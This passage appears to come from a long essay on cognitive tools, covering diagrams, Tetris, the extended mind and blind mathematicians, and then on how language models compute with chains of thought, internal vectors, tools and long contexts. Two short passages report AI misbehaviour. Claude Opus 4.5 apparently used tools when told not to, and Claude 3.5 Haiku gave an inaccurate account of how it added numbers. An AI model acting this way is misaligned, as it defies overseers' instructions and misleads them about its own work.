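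Their example has two weights, three pulleys and several ropes. The problem is to find the second weight, given that the first is 1 and everything balances. The first weight hangs from a rope that passes over pulley A, so both sides of that rope carry 1, and the rope holding up pulley A carries 2. That second rope runs over pulley B and under pulley C, so both sides of it pull pulley C upwards, with a total force of 2 + 2 = 4. The second weight hangs from pulley C and from the far end of the first rope, so it weighs 4 + 1 = 5.

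This is easy to follow with a sketch but hard to follow from a description. Larkin and Simon counted the checks needed by an idealised solver that searches a list of statements in order. It checks statements 138 times to complete seven inferences. The last inference alone takes 31 checks, because the solver must find two ropes mentioned far apart and confirm that no other rope supports the weight. With a diagram, the solver moves from each object to one connected to it. It never has more than two options for its next step, and the few wrong choices fail immediately.

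Larkin and Simon did not test people here, and the figure of 138 depends on their assumption that the solver searches line by line. Someone who indexed the statements by object would need far fewer checks without drawing anything. The diagram provides an index by location, which human vision is very good at using. A diagram can also make visible what a description leaves implicit. Anyone who draws "a line crosses two parallel lines" will see eight angles that are not mentioned in the sentence.

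The reader of a diagram still has to know what to look for, as a chess player does at the board. Larkin and Simon suggest that physics students who refuse to draw diagrams may lack the rules for reasoning from them, in which case drawing one would be of little use to them.

### Moving things in order to think

People also move objects around to make a problem easier. In *On Distinguishing Epistemic from Pragmatic Action*, Kirsh and Maglio (1994) call a physical action epistemic if its main purpose is to help a person think with less memory, fewer steps or less risk of error. A pragmatic action brings the person physically closer to a goal. Sorting nuts and bolts before assembling a machine is partly epistemic, because it saves searching later.

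Their main evidence comes from Tetris, a video game in which shapes fall down a screen and the player turns and shifts them to fill complete rows. Players could rotate a shape mentally, decide where it fits and then press only the necessary keys, but they often turn it more than they need to, or push it to the wall and back, apparently to count columns from the wall. According to figures from this research that Andy Clark and David Chalmers later quoted, a physical quarter turn takes about 100 milliseconds, plus 200 to choose the button, while the same turn in the mind takes about a second. The extra key presses can therefore save time, which matters because a shape falls five squares a second at the starting speed and ten at top speed, on a screen 30 squares high.

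Researchers disagree about whether expert Tetris players make more of these extra moves than beginners. Maglio, Wenger and Copeland say in *The Benefits of Epistemic Action Outweigh the Costs* that experts routinely rotate shapes more than the game requires, perhaps because seeing a shape in several positions makes it easier to recognise where it fits. In *Use of Complementary Actions Decreases with Expertise*, Destefano, Lindstedt and Gray (2011) recorded 173 games by 59 tournament players, whose top qualifying scores ranged from 867 to 236,305, and found that the best players made very few such moves. Under the loosest definitions, the moves became more common as skill rose to a modest level, then declined among better players.

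Destefano and colleagues studied a much wider range of players than the earlier studies did, which makes their result more convincing on this point. However, they could not determine players' intentions from computer logs, and a player who changes plan in the middle of a move leaves much the same record as one who is testing a position. They accept that epistemic actions exist. They had expected practice to make mental operations faster and so reduce the need for physical ones, which would mean that people use physical actions only when these are quicker than working something out in their heads.

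### New things to think with

Some tools also give people ideas they probably wouldn't have formed otherwise. Harry Beck's 1933 map of the London Underground dropped true distances and kept only the order of stations and the connections between lines. Passengers who learned the map could plan a journey as a sequence of changes without thinking about the streets above. Similarly, someone who models a business in a spreadsheet can change a price and see the effects across the whole company, and may eventually come to think of the company as a set of linked numbers.

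Mathematicians often invent such aids for themselves. Nobody can see a solid body in hundreds of dimensions, but deliberately inaccurate drawings help Vitali Milman reason about them. He draws bodies that bulge outwards as spiky shapes, to remind himself that nearly all their volume lies close to the surface. For a ball of radius 1 in n dimensions, the share of the volume within 0.01 of the surface is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is about 3 per cent in three dimensions and more than 99 per cent in 500.

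Many of the images experts reason with stay private. William Thurston recalled a fellow mathematician, Andrew Gleason, saying that he pictured the elements of certain groups arranging themselves in circles but would never tell his students that. The image made immediate sense to Thurston, who remembered struggling as a student to see a group as more than a collection of symbols and theorems. Computer programs that displayed more of what experts picture might teach other people to think the same way.

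The evidence here is mostly testimony from people who found a representation useful. It is good evidence that representations change what comes easily to mind, but showing that an idea had been impossible beforehand would take much more. In Milman's case, anyone who can do the algebra can get the same fact from the short formula.

### Instruments and what they discard

Instruments extend the senses as well as memory. Galileo saw the moons of Jupiter directly through his telescope, but most modern instruments record signals that no human sense can detect. An infrared telescope, for instance, turns radiation into electrical charge and then into numbers. Software removes known defects, and people see the result only after someone has chosen how to turn the numbers into a graph or an image with visible colours.

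Each conversion can lose information. Many astronomical cameras record brightness on a scale of 65,536 levels, while an ordinary computer screen shows 256 shades of grey. If the software spreads the whole scale evenly over the screen's shades, each shade represents 256 different readings, and a faint cloud of gas may disappear into the background. An astronomer can recover it by spreading a narrow part of the scale over all the shades, though this loses detail elsewhere, or by having a program search the original numbers. Both methods rely on the original file, which still contains the differences missing from the display.

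Other losses are permanent. At ATLAS, a detector on the Large Hadron Collider, bunches of protons cross up to 40 million times a second. During the run from 2015 to 2018, its filters kept about a thousand crossings each second, or one in 40,000, and discarded the rest because nobody could store them all. Physicists chose the filters to catch events they thought worth studying. If something unexpected occurred in a discarded crossing, no later analysis by a person or a machine can find it.

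People still get far more information than their senses alone could give them. The example shows that perception is only one of several limits on how much information gets from an event to a conclusion, and that replacing the human reader would ease only that limit.

### Are tools part of the mind?

Clark and Chalmers argued in *The Extended Mind* (1998) that the tools people rely on, such as paper and instruments, can be part of the mind itself. Their principle is that something outside the head is part of the cognitive process if it does a job that everyone would call cognitive inside the head. They imagine Inga, who remembers that the museum she wants to visit is on 53rd Street, and Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and looks up the address in a notebook he always carries. They say Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street before he opened the notebook, just as Inga believed it before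 she recalled it.

They don't extend this to every tool. Otto always has the notebook with him, finds things in it easily, trusts it without checking, and accepted each entry when he wrote it down. A library book he might one day borrow meets none of these conditions.

The main objection comes from Frederick Adams and Kenneth Aizawa, who argue that Clark and Chalmers mistake working closely with a mind for being part of one. A pianist depends on the piano throughout a performance, but nobody concludes that the piano is part of the pianist. Adams and Aizawa also point out that marks in a notebook have meaning only because people give it to them, and that human memory has features notebooks lack, such as better recall of the last items on a list. A defender can answer that the notebook's role matters, not the details of how it works, since a creature whose memory worked differently from ours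 would still have a memory.

The objection seems right that close interaction alone is not enough to make the notebook part of Otto's mind. But where we draw the boundary of the mind has little bearing on what Otto can do. Whether or not the notebook is part of his mind, he still has to find the page and read it, which takes a few seconds and some of his limited attention.

### Does reasoning need perception?

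Supporters of embodied cognition raise a more serious problem for the argument that machines could reason past human limits. In their view, seeing that two letters belong together, or turning a shape to see where it fits, is already reasoning. They reject the argument's assumption that perception is a slow channel carrying data to a separate thinker. If perception is part of reasoning, removing it would take away some of the reasoning rather than speed it up.

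The spacing experiments support this view as an account of how people usually do algebra, but they don't show that algebra has to be done this way. When students accepted a false equation, the rule that made their answer wrong didn't depend on how the symbols looked, and a simple program that ignores spaces would have judged every equation correctly. An embodied theorist could reply that people invented the notation and that a program's symbols mean something only to people. That may well be true, but the program can still get the answers right without seeing the symbols. The view is stronger where no one has written down a complete set of rules, as when a mathematician decides which picture to draw.

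Blind mathematicians provide another test. Nicholas Saunderson, who lost his sight to smallpox at about age one, held Isaac Newton's former chair at Cambridge from 1711 and calculated by touch, using pins on a board. Bernard Morin, blind from age six, worked out in the 1960s how to turn a sphere inside out without tearing or creasing it, while letting its surface pass through itself. This is one of the hardest problems in geometry to picture, even for sighted people.

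In a 2018 study, Marie Amalric, Isabelle Denghien and Stanislas Dehaene scanned the brains of three blind professional mathematicians, one of them blind from birth. When judging spoken mathematical statements, they used much the same network of brain areas as sighted mathematicians. Areas that normally process vision were also active, which may reflect mental imagery or a new use for those areas.

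So advanced mathematics does not depend on sight, and any version of the embodied view that requires sight for it is wrong. But Saunderson had his pins and Morin could explore shapes with his hands, so both may have reasoned spatially through touch and movement, as the broader embodied view would predict. These cases cannot show whether a person could reason without any perceptual experience, because every mathematician studied so far had at least some senses to learn with.

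## Do machines compute directly, or do they need tools too?

A computer can multiply 68 by 47 without looking at anything or writing anything down, because its processor has a circuit for multiplication. A language model runs on a computer but has no automatic access to that circuit, so it doesn't necessarily multiply in the same way.

### The same multiplication on a processor and in a network

A processor stores numbers in binary, where 68 is 1000100, or 64 + 4. To multiply 47 by 68, its multiplication circuit makes a copy of 47 for each 1 in 1000100, shifts each copy into its column and adds them up. The shifted copies are 47 × 64 = 3,008 and 47 × 4 = 188, which add up to 3,196. This is the method taught in school, except that multiplying by 0 or 1 needs no times table. The circuit makes all the copies at once, so the multiplication takes about a billionth of a second.

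Most processors can directly multiply numbers of only up to 64 binary digits, or about 19 decimal digits. To multiply longer numbers, a program has to split them into pieces, multiply the pieces and keep the partial results in memory, much as a person keeps them on paper.

A language model constantly uses the multiplication circuit, but to run its neural network rather than to solve the arithmetic problems it is given. Nearly all of today's language models are transformers, neural networks that turn each token into a long list of numbers, or vector, and pass these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies the vectors by weights, which are numbers fixed during training. One run through the whole stack is called a forward pass. A model with eight billion weights does roughly eight billion multiplications in each pass, but none of them has to be 68 × 47. The symbol "68" arrives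 as a vector of several thousand numbers, and nothing links that vector to 1000100, the binary form of 68. Similarly, people's neurons combine electrical signals all day, but this doesn't make people good at arithmetic.

The table shows four ways to get 3,196. A chain of thought is a series of intermediate steps that a language model writes and then reads back.

| Route | What happens | Where the partial results are |
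|---|---|---|
| Processor | 3,008 + 188 = 3,196 | In the circuit |
| Network answering at once | The layers turn the vectors for 68 and 47 into the first part of the answer, then the next | In the vectors |
| Network with a chain of thought | It writes 68 × 40 = 2,720, then 68 × 7 = 476, then the sum | In text that it reads back |
| Network with a calculator | It writes a request, a separate program multiplies, and it reads the result | In the program |

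A chain of thought makes the arithmetic easier, but the network still has to compute 68 × 7 in its own layers. With a calculator, it has to call the tool when it would help and copy the numbers correctly.

### How language models add

*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) examines what happens inside three language models when they answer a sum directly. It tests the models, which have six to eight billion weights each, on all 10,000 sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 99. Llama3.1-8B got 98.0 per cent right, GPT-J 80.5 per cent and Pythia-6.9B 77.2 per cent, whereas a processor would get every sum right.

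They found that the models represent a number a as a kind of helix. Part of the vector grows steadily with a, and other parts go round in circles:

B(a) = [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), …], with T = 2, 5, 10 and 100.

Each value of T works like a clock face with T marks. The ten-mark face gives a number's last digit, the two-mark face shows whether it is odd or even, and the hundred-mark face gives its position among the numbers up to 100. A model can add 36 and 59 by moving around these faces. On the ten-mark face, moving 9 marks forward from 6 leads to 5. On the hundred-mark face, moving 59 marks forward from 36 leads to 95.

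In GPT-J, which has 28 layers, parts of the middle layers copy the two helices to the position where the answer will appear. Layers 14 to 18 then build the helix for the sum, and the remaining layers turn it into a token. Exactly how layers 14 to 18 build the new helix is less clear.

A pattern can exist in a model's vectors without the model using it. To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran it on a sum with a changed first number, then overwrote part of its internal state with the helix for the original number. If the model relied on the helix, its score for the original answer should rise. It rose by 7.21, compared with 8.34 when they copied in the complete original state and 3.09 when they used a polynomial curve with the same number of terms. Deleting the helix hurt addition about as much as deleting the whole state. For multiplying by 1.5, the helix raised the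 score by only 5.16, compared with 7.86 for the complete state, so it probably isn't the only way these models represent numbers. Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues had argued in 2024 that models do arithmetic with a collection of rules of thumb in separate neurons rather than a single method.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a study of a larger model, supports some of both accounts. It describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path through the network estimates that the answer is near 92, while a parallel path works out that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 must end in 5. Together they give 95. The second path depends on something like a memorised table of single-digit sums, which the model also used when nobody had asked for a sum. For instance, the table was active when the model predicted the year of a journal article from its volume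 number, in a case where volume 1 appeared in 1960 and volume 36 in 1995.

When asked how it got 95, the model said it added the ones and carried the 1. People explain addition this way in the text the model learned from, but the researchers didn't see the model do this. They caution that their method captures only a fraction of the computation, even on short prompts. Still, altering the paths they found could change the answer, so those paths are probably a real part of how the model adds.

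All this counts as direct computation, since the models answer without writing steps or calling a program. But it is a learned skill that can go wrong, like a person's mental arithmetic, and its accuracy on small numbers doesn't carry over to large ones.

### Why long multiplication is hard to learn

Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, trained small transformers to multiply two four-digit numbers. With ordinary training on questions and answers, networks with two and twelve layers both got less than 1 per cent right. Size eventually helps, but an earlier team's model with two billion weights still reached only 95 per cent.

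The same two-layer network reached 100 per cent with a different training method. At first, each example included the written steps, which for 12 × 34 were 48, 360 and the running total of 408. With each round of training, the researchers deleted some of the steps, starting from the beginning, until only the question and the answer remained. Because the network was still trained to give the right answer, it learned to do the missing steps in its vectors.

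The arithmetic explains why ordinary training failed. To multiply 68 by 47 one column at a time, starting from the right:

- 8 × 7 = 56. Write 6 and carry 5.
- (6 × 7) + (8 × 4) + 5 = 79. Write 9 and carry 7.
- (6 × 4) + 7 = 31. Write 31.

The last digit of the answer depends on one product of digits, while the next needs two more products and a carry. With four-digit numbers, the middle columns depend on most of the sixteen products. With ordinary training, the network quickly learned the two rightmost digits and the leftmost one, and later the third from the right, but it never learned the other four. Each small adjustment to its weights improved the digits it could already partly predict, and none moved it towards collecting all the products.

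The successful network did collect them. Its first layer multiplied pairs of digits and stored the results at different positions in the text, and its second layer fetched the ones it needed for each column. Bai and colleagues confirmed this explanation by training a new network to also predict the running total for each column. That network learned to multiply perfectly without being trained on the written steps. A network can therefore have enough layers for a calculation and still fail to learn it.

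*On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) attributes the difficulty of multiplication to layout. In a line of text, digits that long multiplication combines can be far apart. If the products are arranged in a two-dimensional grid, each step needs only neighbouring cells, and a network with 321 parameters is enough. People also did better in the experiments with diagrams and spaced equations when related items were placed together. But the researchers chose the grid because they knew how multiplication works. A language model would have to find such a layout on its own for each new kind of problem.

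### Why some problems need written steps

Other problems are hard for transformers because they require many steps, each of which depends on the result of the one before. A forward pass has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many operations it can do in sequence, however many it does in parallel.

Suppose a magician hides a ball under one of five cups and swaps pairs of cups. Someone watching can update the ball's position after each swap. A network that must answer in a single pass needs a method with fewer sequential steps. It could combine the swaps in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on, which reduces 1,000 swaps to one rearrangement in ten rounds. But the number of rounds still grows with the number of swaps, while the network has a fixed number of layers.

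TC⁰ is the class of problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve when each gate can count how many of its inputs are on and the number of gates grows no faster than some power of the input's length. A transformer that answers in one pass cannot solve any problem outside this class. If a widely held conjecture is true, the cup problem is outside it. *Let Me Think!* (2025) uses the same reasoning to argue that a transformer cannot tell in one pass whether a path connects two given points in a large network.

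Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) show in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* that how much computational power a transformer gains from written steps depends on how the number of steps grows with the input length n.

| Written steps allowed | For n = 1,000 | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| In proportion to log n | About 10 | Perhaps slightly more, though they found no problem where it helps |
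| In proportion to n | About 1,000 | Also any problem like the cups, where each input moves a system between a fixed number of states |
| Up to some fixed power of n | For n², a million | Exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |

The table is based on a comparison with a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, which reads and writes symbols on a tape according to fixed rules. A transformer can do whatever a Turing machine can do in t steps by writing t tokens, using its chain of thought as the tape. Simulating a transformer that writes t tokens takes a Turing machine about t² + n² steps, ignoring logarithmic factors.

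These results assume that the precision of the numbers inside the transformer grows with the logarithm of the text's length, which is just enough to keep track of positions. The proof that written steps help also assumes two small changes to the standard design and an idealised form of attention, the mechanism by which a transformer draws on earlier tokens. That proof shows that suitable weights exist, but it doesn't show that training would find them. The claims about what a transformer cannot do depend on conjectures that certain classes of problems are different, which most computer scientists accept but nobody has proved.

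Later work has relaxed some assumptions and reached the same overall conclusion. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) shows that even with fixed-precision numbers, a transformer that writes T steps can simulate any logic circuit with T gates. According to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), essentially all known results still place transformers without a chain of thought inside TC⁰, while transformers with an unlimited chain of thought can simulate any Turing machine.

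This limit applies only to inputs that grow without bound, while a real model has a fixed number of layers and a maximum input length. If each of GPT-J's 28 layers could do one round of pairing, it could in theory follow 2²⁸ swaps, or about 268 million, in a single pass. When models lose track of far shorter sequences, it is probably because training didn't produce such a method. The theory matters more for problems where nobody knows a way to combine steps in parallel, such as working out what a large set of rules of the form "if A and B, then C" implies. Long multiplication is not one of these problems, because circuits of fixed depth can do it.

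Alan Turing based his 1936 machine on a person calculating in pencil on squared paper. A transformer with an unlimited chain of thought can solve exactly the problems a Turing machine can, and therefore the same problems as an idealised person with unlimited paper.

### Reasoning in vectors instead of words

Writing is a narrow channel for a network as well. Llama3.1-8B chooses each token from about 128,000, so a token carries at most 17 bits. The vector that produces the token holds 4,096 numbers of 16 bits each, or about 65,000 bits. Much of that may be useless, and the model can still use the vectors of earlier tokens when it processes later ones. But a result from the last layer can return to the first layer only through the chosen token.

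In 2024, Shibo Hao and colleagues removed this restriction in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*. They trained GPT-2, a small model, to sometimes skip choosing a token and use its last vector as the next input. During training, they gradually replaced written steps with these vectors. On logic puzzles that required planning ahead, the model got 97.0 per cent right, compared with 77.5 per cent for the same model with written steps, and it used about 14 steps instead of 49 tokens. On school mathematics problems, it was less accurate than the written method, with 34.1 per cent right compared with 42.9 per cent.

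One explanation for the better result on puzzles is that a vector can keep several options open, while a written word commits the model to one. Hanlin Zhu and colleagues showed in 2025 how a two-layer transformer could search a map this way. It keeps all the points it has reached in a single vector and, at each step, adds those one connection further away. On a map of 1,000 stations with no two more than 30 stops apart, it needs about 30 steps. For a model that writes out its steps, the best proof they knew of guaranteed an answer within a number of steps that grows with the square of the number of stations, or about a million here.

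Also in 2025, Jonas Geiping and colleagues trained a model with 3.5 billion weights that can run one block of its layers as many times as needed before it produces a token. The network that Bai and colleagues taught to multiply is another example. It learned to carry out within two layers the steps it had previously written out, although those layers can do only a fixed amount of work.

These are all small models by current standards. The leading models in January 2026 still typically wrote very long chains of thought on problems with many steps. Training with vectors is also slower, because the network must compute each vector before starting the next, whereas it can process all the words of a written example at once. Written steps also have the advantage that people can read them, though what a model writes doesn't always match what it did, as with the sum of 36 and 59.

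### What tools add

Koplow, Galanti and Poggio (2026), in *Tool Building as a Path to "Superintelligence"*, tested how well models cope with many steps when they can run programs and when they can't. They started from a theory by Shai Shalev-Shwartz and Amnon Shashua, who argued in 2025 that a model could solve very hard problems by proposing steps, checking them and going back after mistakes. This works if the probability γ of proposing a useful next step doesn't collapse as the solution gets longer. For a solution of up to T steps and an accepted risk of failure δ, the amount of search grows in proportion to

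T × log(T/δ) / γ.

If γ falls from one half to 1 in 220, for example, the search takes 110 times as long.

Their benchmark measures γ on a puzzle about switches. The hidden rule is a list of terms, each of which is on when four particular switches are all on. The outcome is 1 if an odd number of terms are on, and 0 otherwise. The model is given the terms found so far and 32 rows of switch settings with their outcomes, and has to find the next term. One of that term's four switches is already known, so the model must pick the other three out of twelve. There are 220 possibilities, so the chance of guessing correctly is less than half a per cent.

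To solve it, the model works out how many of the known terms are on in each row. If three are on and the outcome is 0, the new term must also be on, to make the number even. It then finds the switches that are on in every row where the new term is on. With 127 known terms and 32 rows, this takes about 4,000 simple checks. These checks are unavoidable because the settings are chosen so that the outcomes look random to a solver that ignores the earlier terms, and the earlier terms alone give no information about the next one.

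Small models from the Qwen3 family did fairly well with a few known terms but fell close to chance by 31 terms. The larger models, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, did far better. When they could run programs, they found the next term almost every time, even with 127 known terms. When the researchers told them not to use tools, they did much worse as the list grew. In a later version of the paper, Koplow and colleagues report the same pattern in newer models. With 255 known terms, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 were close to chance without tools and almost perfect when they could run code.

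The first experiment was small. Each large model answered 60 questions across three lengths and two conditions, or about ten per combination. Claude Opus 4.5 also seems to have often used tools when told not to, which raised its score in the no-tools condition. Neither problem is likely to explain such a large difference, particularly since the later models show it too.

The puzzle strongly favours tools, because a few lines of code solve it exactly. The experiment shows that models are good at describing a calculation but bad at carrying out thousands of its steps themselves. It doesn't test problems for which nobody knows what program to write, so Koplow and colleagues go well beyond the evidence when they conclude that progress towards superintelligence depends less on longer search than on systems that can build and use tools.

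It also leaves out the question of whether a model would think of using a tool. *Lomekwi* (2026) offers a way to measure this by splitting an agent's success rate S into parts:

S = C × R × E + G.

Here C is the probability that the agent gathers what the tool requires, R the probability that it then builds the tool, and E the probability that it succeeds once it has built it. G is the probability that it succeeds without the tool. If C and E are both 0.9 and R is 0.3, the tool contributes only 0.24, mainly because the agent often fails to see that the parts make something useful. In the switch puzzle, the models already had a way to run code, so they mostly didn't have to solve this part of the problem.

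Using a tool also has some of the same drawbacks for a model as for a person. To run a program on the 32 rows, the model usually has to copy them out token by token, and it can make a mistake in copying, just as someone can mistype a number into a calculator.

### Could a machine have a sense for code?

Yudkowsky's idea of a codic cortex, or sense for code, is more ambitious than workarounds such as the calculator and the chain of thought. Sotala treats it as one example of a new mental module, a part of a mind that specialises in one kind of information. Such a module can be efficient because it uses regularities in its material that a general method would have to discover each time. People can take in new kinds of information only through their existing senses. A belt that always vibrates on its north side can give its wearer a feeling for direction, but the signal still comes through the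 skin.

Yudkowsky gives the example of two programs that compute the Fibonacci numbers (1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and so on, where each number is the sum of the previous two). One program calls itself to get the two previous numbers, and the other keeps track of the last two numbers and adds them to get the next. The two programs look quite different, but a mind with a codic sense would perceive them as the same.

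Whether the two programs are the same depends on what someone wants to know. They give identical answers, but to find the thirtieth number, the simplest version of the first calls itself more than two million times, while the second does about thirty additions. A programmer choosing between them needs to see that difference. Turing's work also implies that no procedure can decide, for every pair of programs, whether they always give the same answers, so a codic sense would have to be fallible, as eyesight is, or work only on some programs.

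To test whether a machine has this sense, researchers could look for an internal pattern that appears for unfamiliar programs that do the same job, but not for near copies that do something else. The pattern would have to arise within a forward pass, without written steps or running the code, and changing it should change what the model does with the program. A correct answer about two programs would not be enough, since the machine might have run both or recognised a textbook example. To show that people lack the sense, researchers would also have to compare the model with programmers given just as little time to look.

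Researchers can already do some of this for ordinary language. When Anthropic's researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in several languages, the same internal components for smallness and for opposites were active each time. Claude 3.5 Haiku shared more than twice as high a proportion of its components between languages as a smaller model did. Researchers could use the same method on pairs of programs to look for a codic sense. The language result isn't evidence of a new sense, because bilingual people also recognise one meaning in two languages.

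Engineers can also install a module, at least in a very small network. In *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits*, Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024) trained a network to add six-digit numbers, worked out how it did so and copied its weights into a larger network. They then trained the larger network mostly on subtraction. It learned both operations and reused the inserted parts for each. This supports Sotala's idea that a digital mind could take on a ready-made skill, but the experiment did not test whether it could gain a new way of perceiving.

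The best evidence that machines can perceive things people can't comes from images. In 2018, Ryan Poplin and colleagues at Google trained a network on photographs of the retina and found that it could tell men's eyes from women's. Given one photograph of each, it could identify the man's about 97 per cent of the time. Eye specialists had not known that the photographs contained this information. Detecting such a pattern is still far from understanding a large program at a glance.

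### What "direct" can mean today

A language model doesn't need eyes to read or hands to write, so in that sense it already works more directly than a person does. But the text it receives has already been converted into tokens. GPT-J, for example, receives "68" as a single token and has to learn that the token stands for a 6 followed by an 8.

Models can also do short calculations inside a forward pass, and two-digit addition is the best-studied case. They do this less reliably than a processor and use methods they had to learn. For longer calculations they mostly write down steps or call a program, as people do. Work on internal vectors has so far shown an alternative only in small models. No model can use the processor's exact arithmetic on the numbers in a question without a tool. Nobody has demonstrated the proposed sense for code.

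According to the third step of the argument, a machine could keep its material inside and operate on it there. Ordinary software already does this, but it can only follow the program written for it. Language models can decide what needs calculating, but they have to pass much of the calculation to tools. A machine that could both decide what to calculate and do the calculation internally would fit the argument much better. Koplow and colleagues suggest one way to achieve this, by letting models apply programs directly to their own inputs instead of copying the data out first.

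## What does a larger working memory make possible?

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom treats it as clear that machines could have much better working memories than people. The reading-group guide *Superintelligence 5* says only that better memory looks feasible. When the group discussed the chapter online in 2014, one participant asked why this should be clear. If working memory is like a sheet of paper kept to one side, the participant said, people more or less have that already. If it means actively juggling ideas, the participant saw no particular reason to expect machines to do much better, and admitted not knowing why human working memory is so small.

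Someone replied that a modern computer's memory is closer to a library than a sheet of paper, and the computer can read or overwrite all of it within seconds. Copying out 16 gigabytes by hand, at two characters a second, would take about 250 years. This is a huge practical advantage, but only in storage.

Another reply concerned the work of combining items in working memory. If a mind matches every item with every other, the work grows roughly as n². If it tries the items in every possible order, as it might when fitting them into the slots of a rule, the work grows as n!, or 1 × 2 × 3 and so on up to n. Nine items would then take about three times as much work as five in the first case and about 3,000 times as much in the second. Nobody knows whether either formula describes the brain, but under both of them, combining items soon takes far more work than storing them.

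### Five hundred variables

Suppose a doctor has 500 measurements for each of her patients and wants to know how the measurements are related. She can store them all in a notebook, but if she can think about only four at a time, which is Cowan's estimate, she has to go through them in small groups.

The 500 variables form 500 × 499 / 2 = 124,750 pairs. A view of four variables covers six pairs, so she needs at least 20,792 views to see every pair. At ten seconds per view, that takes about 58 hours, or a week and a half of full-time work.

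Some patterns don't show up in pairs. A risk might appear only when four particular measurements are all high, and to be sure of finding it, the doctor would have to check every set of four. With 500 measurements, there are about 2.57 billion such sets, and checking them at ten seconds each would take about 815 years without a break.

In reality she would write a program. At ten million sets a second, it would finish in just over four minutes, and she would only have to look at the few sets it picked out. She could do this with the same working memory, since she would only need to tell the program what to look for.

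But the program soon runs into the same difficulty. There are about 9 × 10¹⁶ sets of eight variables, and examining them all would take it 290 years. Even a machine that could hold all 500 variables at once couldn't examine every way of combining them.

A pattern can also involve many variables but take little memory to check. Suppose rows of 500 coin tosses are random except that each row has an even number of heads. Any 499 of the coins in a row look completely random, so someone comparing four at a time would not notice the pattern. But a child could check the rule by going along the row and remembering only whether the number of heads so far is odd or even.

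Finding such a rule is harder than checking it. If the rule applies to an unknown selection of the coins, there are 2⁵⁰⁰ possible selections. A computer can still use ordinary algebra to find the right one from slightly more than 500 rows, in roughly a hundred million steps. If some of the rows break the rule at random, no known method is fast, however much memory the machine has. The outcome in all these cases depends on whether anyone knows a good procedure, and a larger working memory is most likely to help when nobody does.

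### How attention relates tokens

Transformers compare items in pairs too, but they make all the comparisons in a layer at nearly the same time. They do this through attention, which uses three vectors that the network computes for each token. The query represents the kind of information that would be useful at that point in the text, the key represents the kind of information the token can supply, and the value is the information itself.

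1. The network multiplies a token's query by the key of each earlier token, number by number, and adds up the products. The result, after some rescaling, is a score for how well the two fit.
2. It turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the total. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.
3. It adds up the values in these proportions and uses the result to update the token's own vector.

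In this way, the word "Premises" on page 40 of a long contract can be interpreted using its definition on page 1, without anyone turning back.

A language model compares each token with itself and every earlier token, which makes n(n + 1)/2 comparisons for n tokens. That is 125,250 for 500 tokens, about as many as the doctor's pairs, and 500,500 for 1,000 tokens, so doubling the text roughly quadruples the comparisons. A million tokens need about 500 billion, and the model repeats the whole process many times in each layer. The rest of the network handles tokens one by one, so its computation only doubles when the text doubles, and in short texts it makes up most of the total. Many models reduce computation by having some layers compare each token with only some of the earlier ones, but they may then miss a connection that full attention would have found.

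Each comparison produces a single number for two tokens. A relationship among three or four tokens has to build up over several layers, so even a transformer doesn't relate all 500 items in one operation.

Longer texts also make it harder to pick out relevant tokens, because the attention weights must add up to 1. If one relevant token scores 10 points higher than every other token, it gets 69 per cent of the weight among 10,000 tokens but only about 2 per cent among a million. *State Representation and Termination for Recursive Reasoning Systems* (2026) attributes poor results on long documents to this effect. A network could compensate by learning to give relevant tokens higher scores. To keep the same weight in a text a hundred times longer, a relevant token would need an extra 4.6 points, so this looks like a training problem and not a fixed limit.

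### How well do models use long texts?

A context window of a million tokens holds about 750,000 English words. This can't be compared directly with the four chunks a person can hold in working memory, partly because tokens and chunks are different units. The four chunks are also what the person is thinking about, whereas most of the text in the window is irrelevant to what the model is working out at a given moment. The window is more like a pile of open books on a desk, so it is more useful to ask how much a model can do with the text than how much text the window holds.

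*Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) sorts tasks by how the amount of work grows with the length of the text. Finding one phrase in unrelated text takes about the same amount of reasoning at any length, and leading models could already do this reliably with more than a million tokens. The OOLONG task requires a model to classify nearly every entry in a long list and then answer a question about the whole list, so the work grows in proportion to the length. OOLONG-Pairs requires it to consider nearly every pair of entries, so the work grows with the square of the length.

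They gave both tasks to GPT-5, whose context window of 272,000 tokens could easily hold either text. They also tried several ways of helping it. In their own method, a program stores the text outside the model, which at first is given little more than the text's length and opening. The model then writes code that splits up the text, passes pieces to other models and saves their answers. The scores are out of 100.

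| Method | OOLONG (131,000 tokens) | OOLONG-Pairs (32,000 tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 reads everything | 44.0 | 0.1 |
| Summarises the text when it gets too long | 46.0 | 0.1 |
| Text outside, code only | 36.0 | 43.9 |
| Text outside, code can call other models | 56.0 | 58.0 |
| The same, with calls nested up to three deep | 58.0 | 76.0 |

The contrast in the first row is the most useful result here. GPT-5 failed almost completely on the shorter text, which took up only about an eighth of its window, so the failure must have been in composition rather than storage. Summaries didn't help, because any entry could turn out to matter. Code helped a lot with the pairs, because a program can go through every one, but code alone didn't help classify the entries.

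The test was small, with 50 questions on OOLONG and 20 on the pairs, and GPT-5 is no longer a leading model. Other models of the time also had trouble with this kind of task. *Oolong* (2025), which introduced the original benchmark, suggests that even strong models could run out of reasoning tokens by checking too much.

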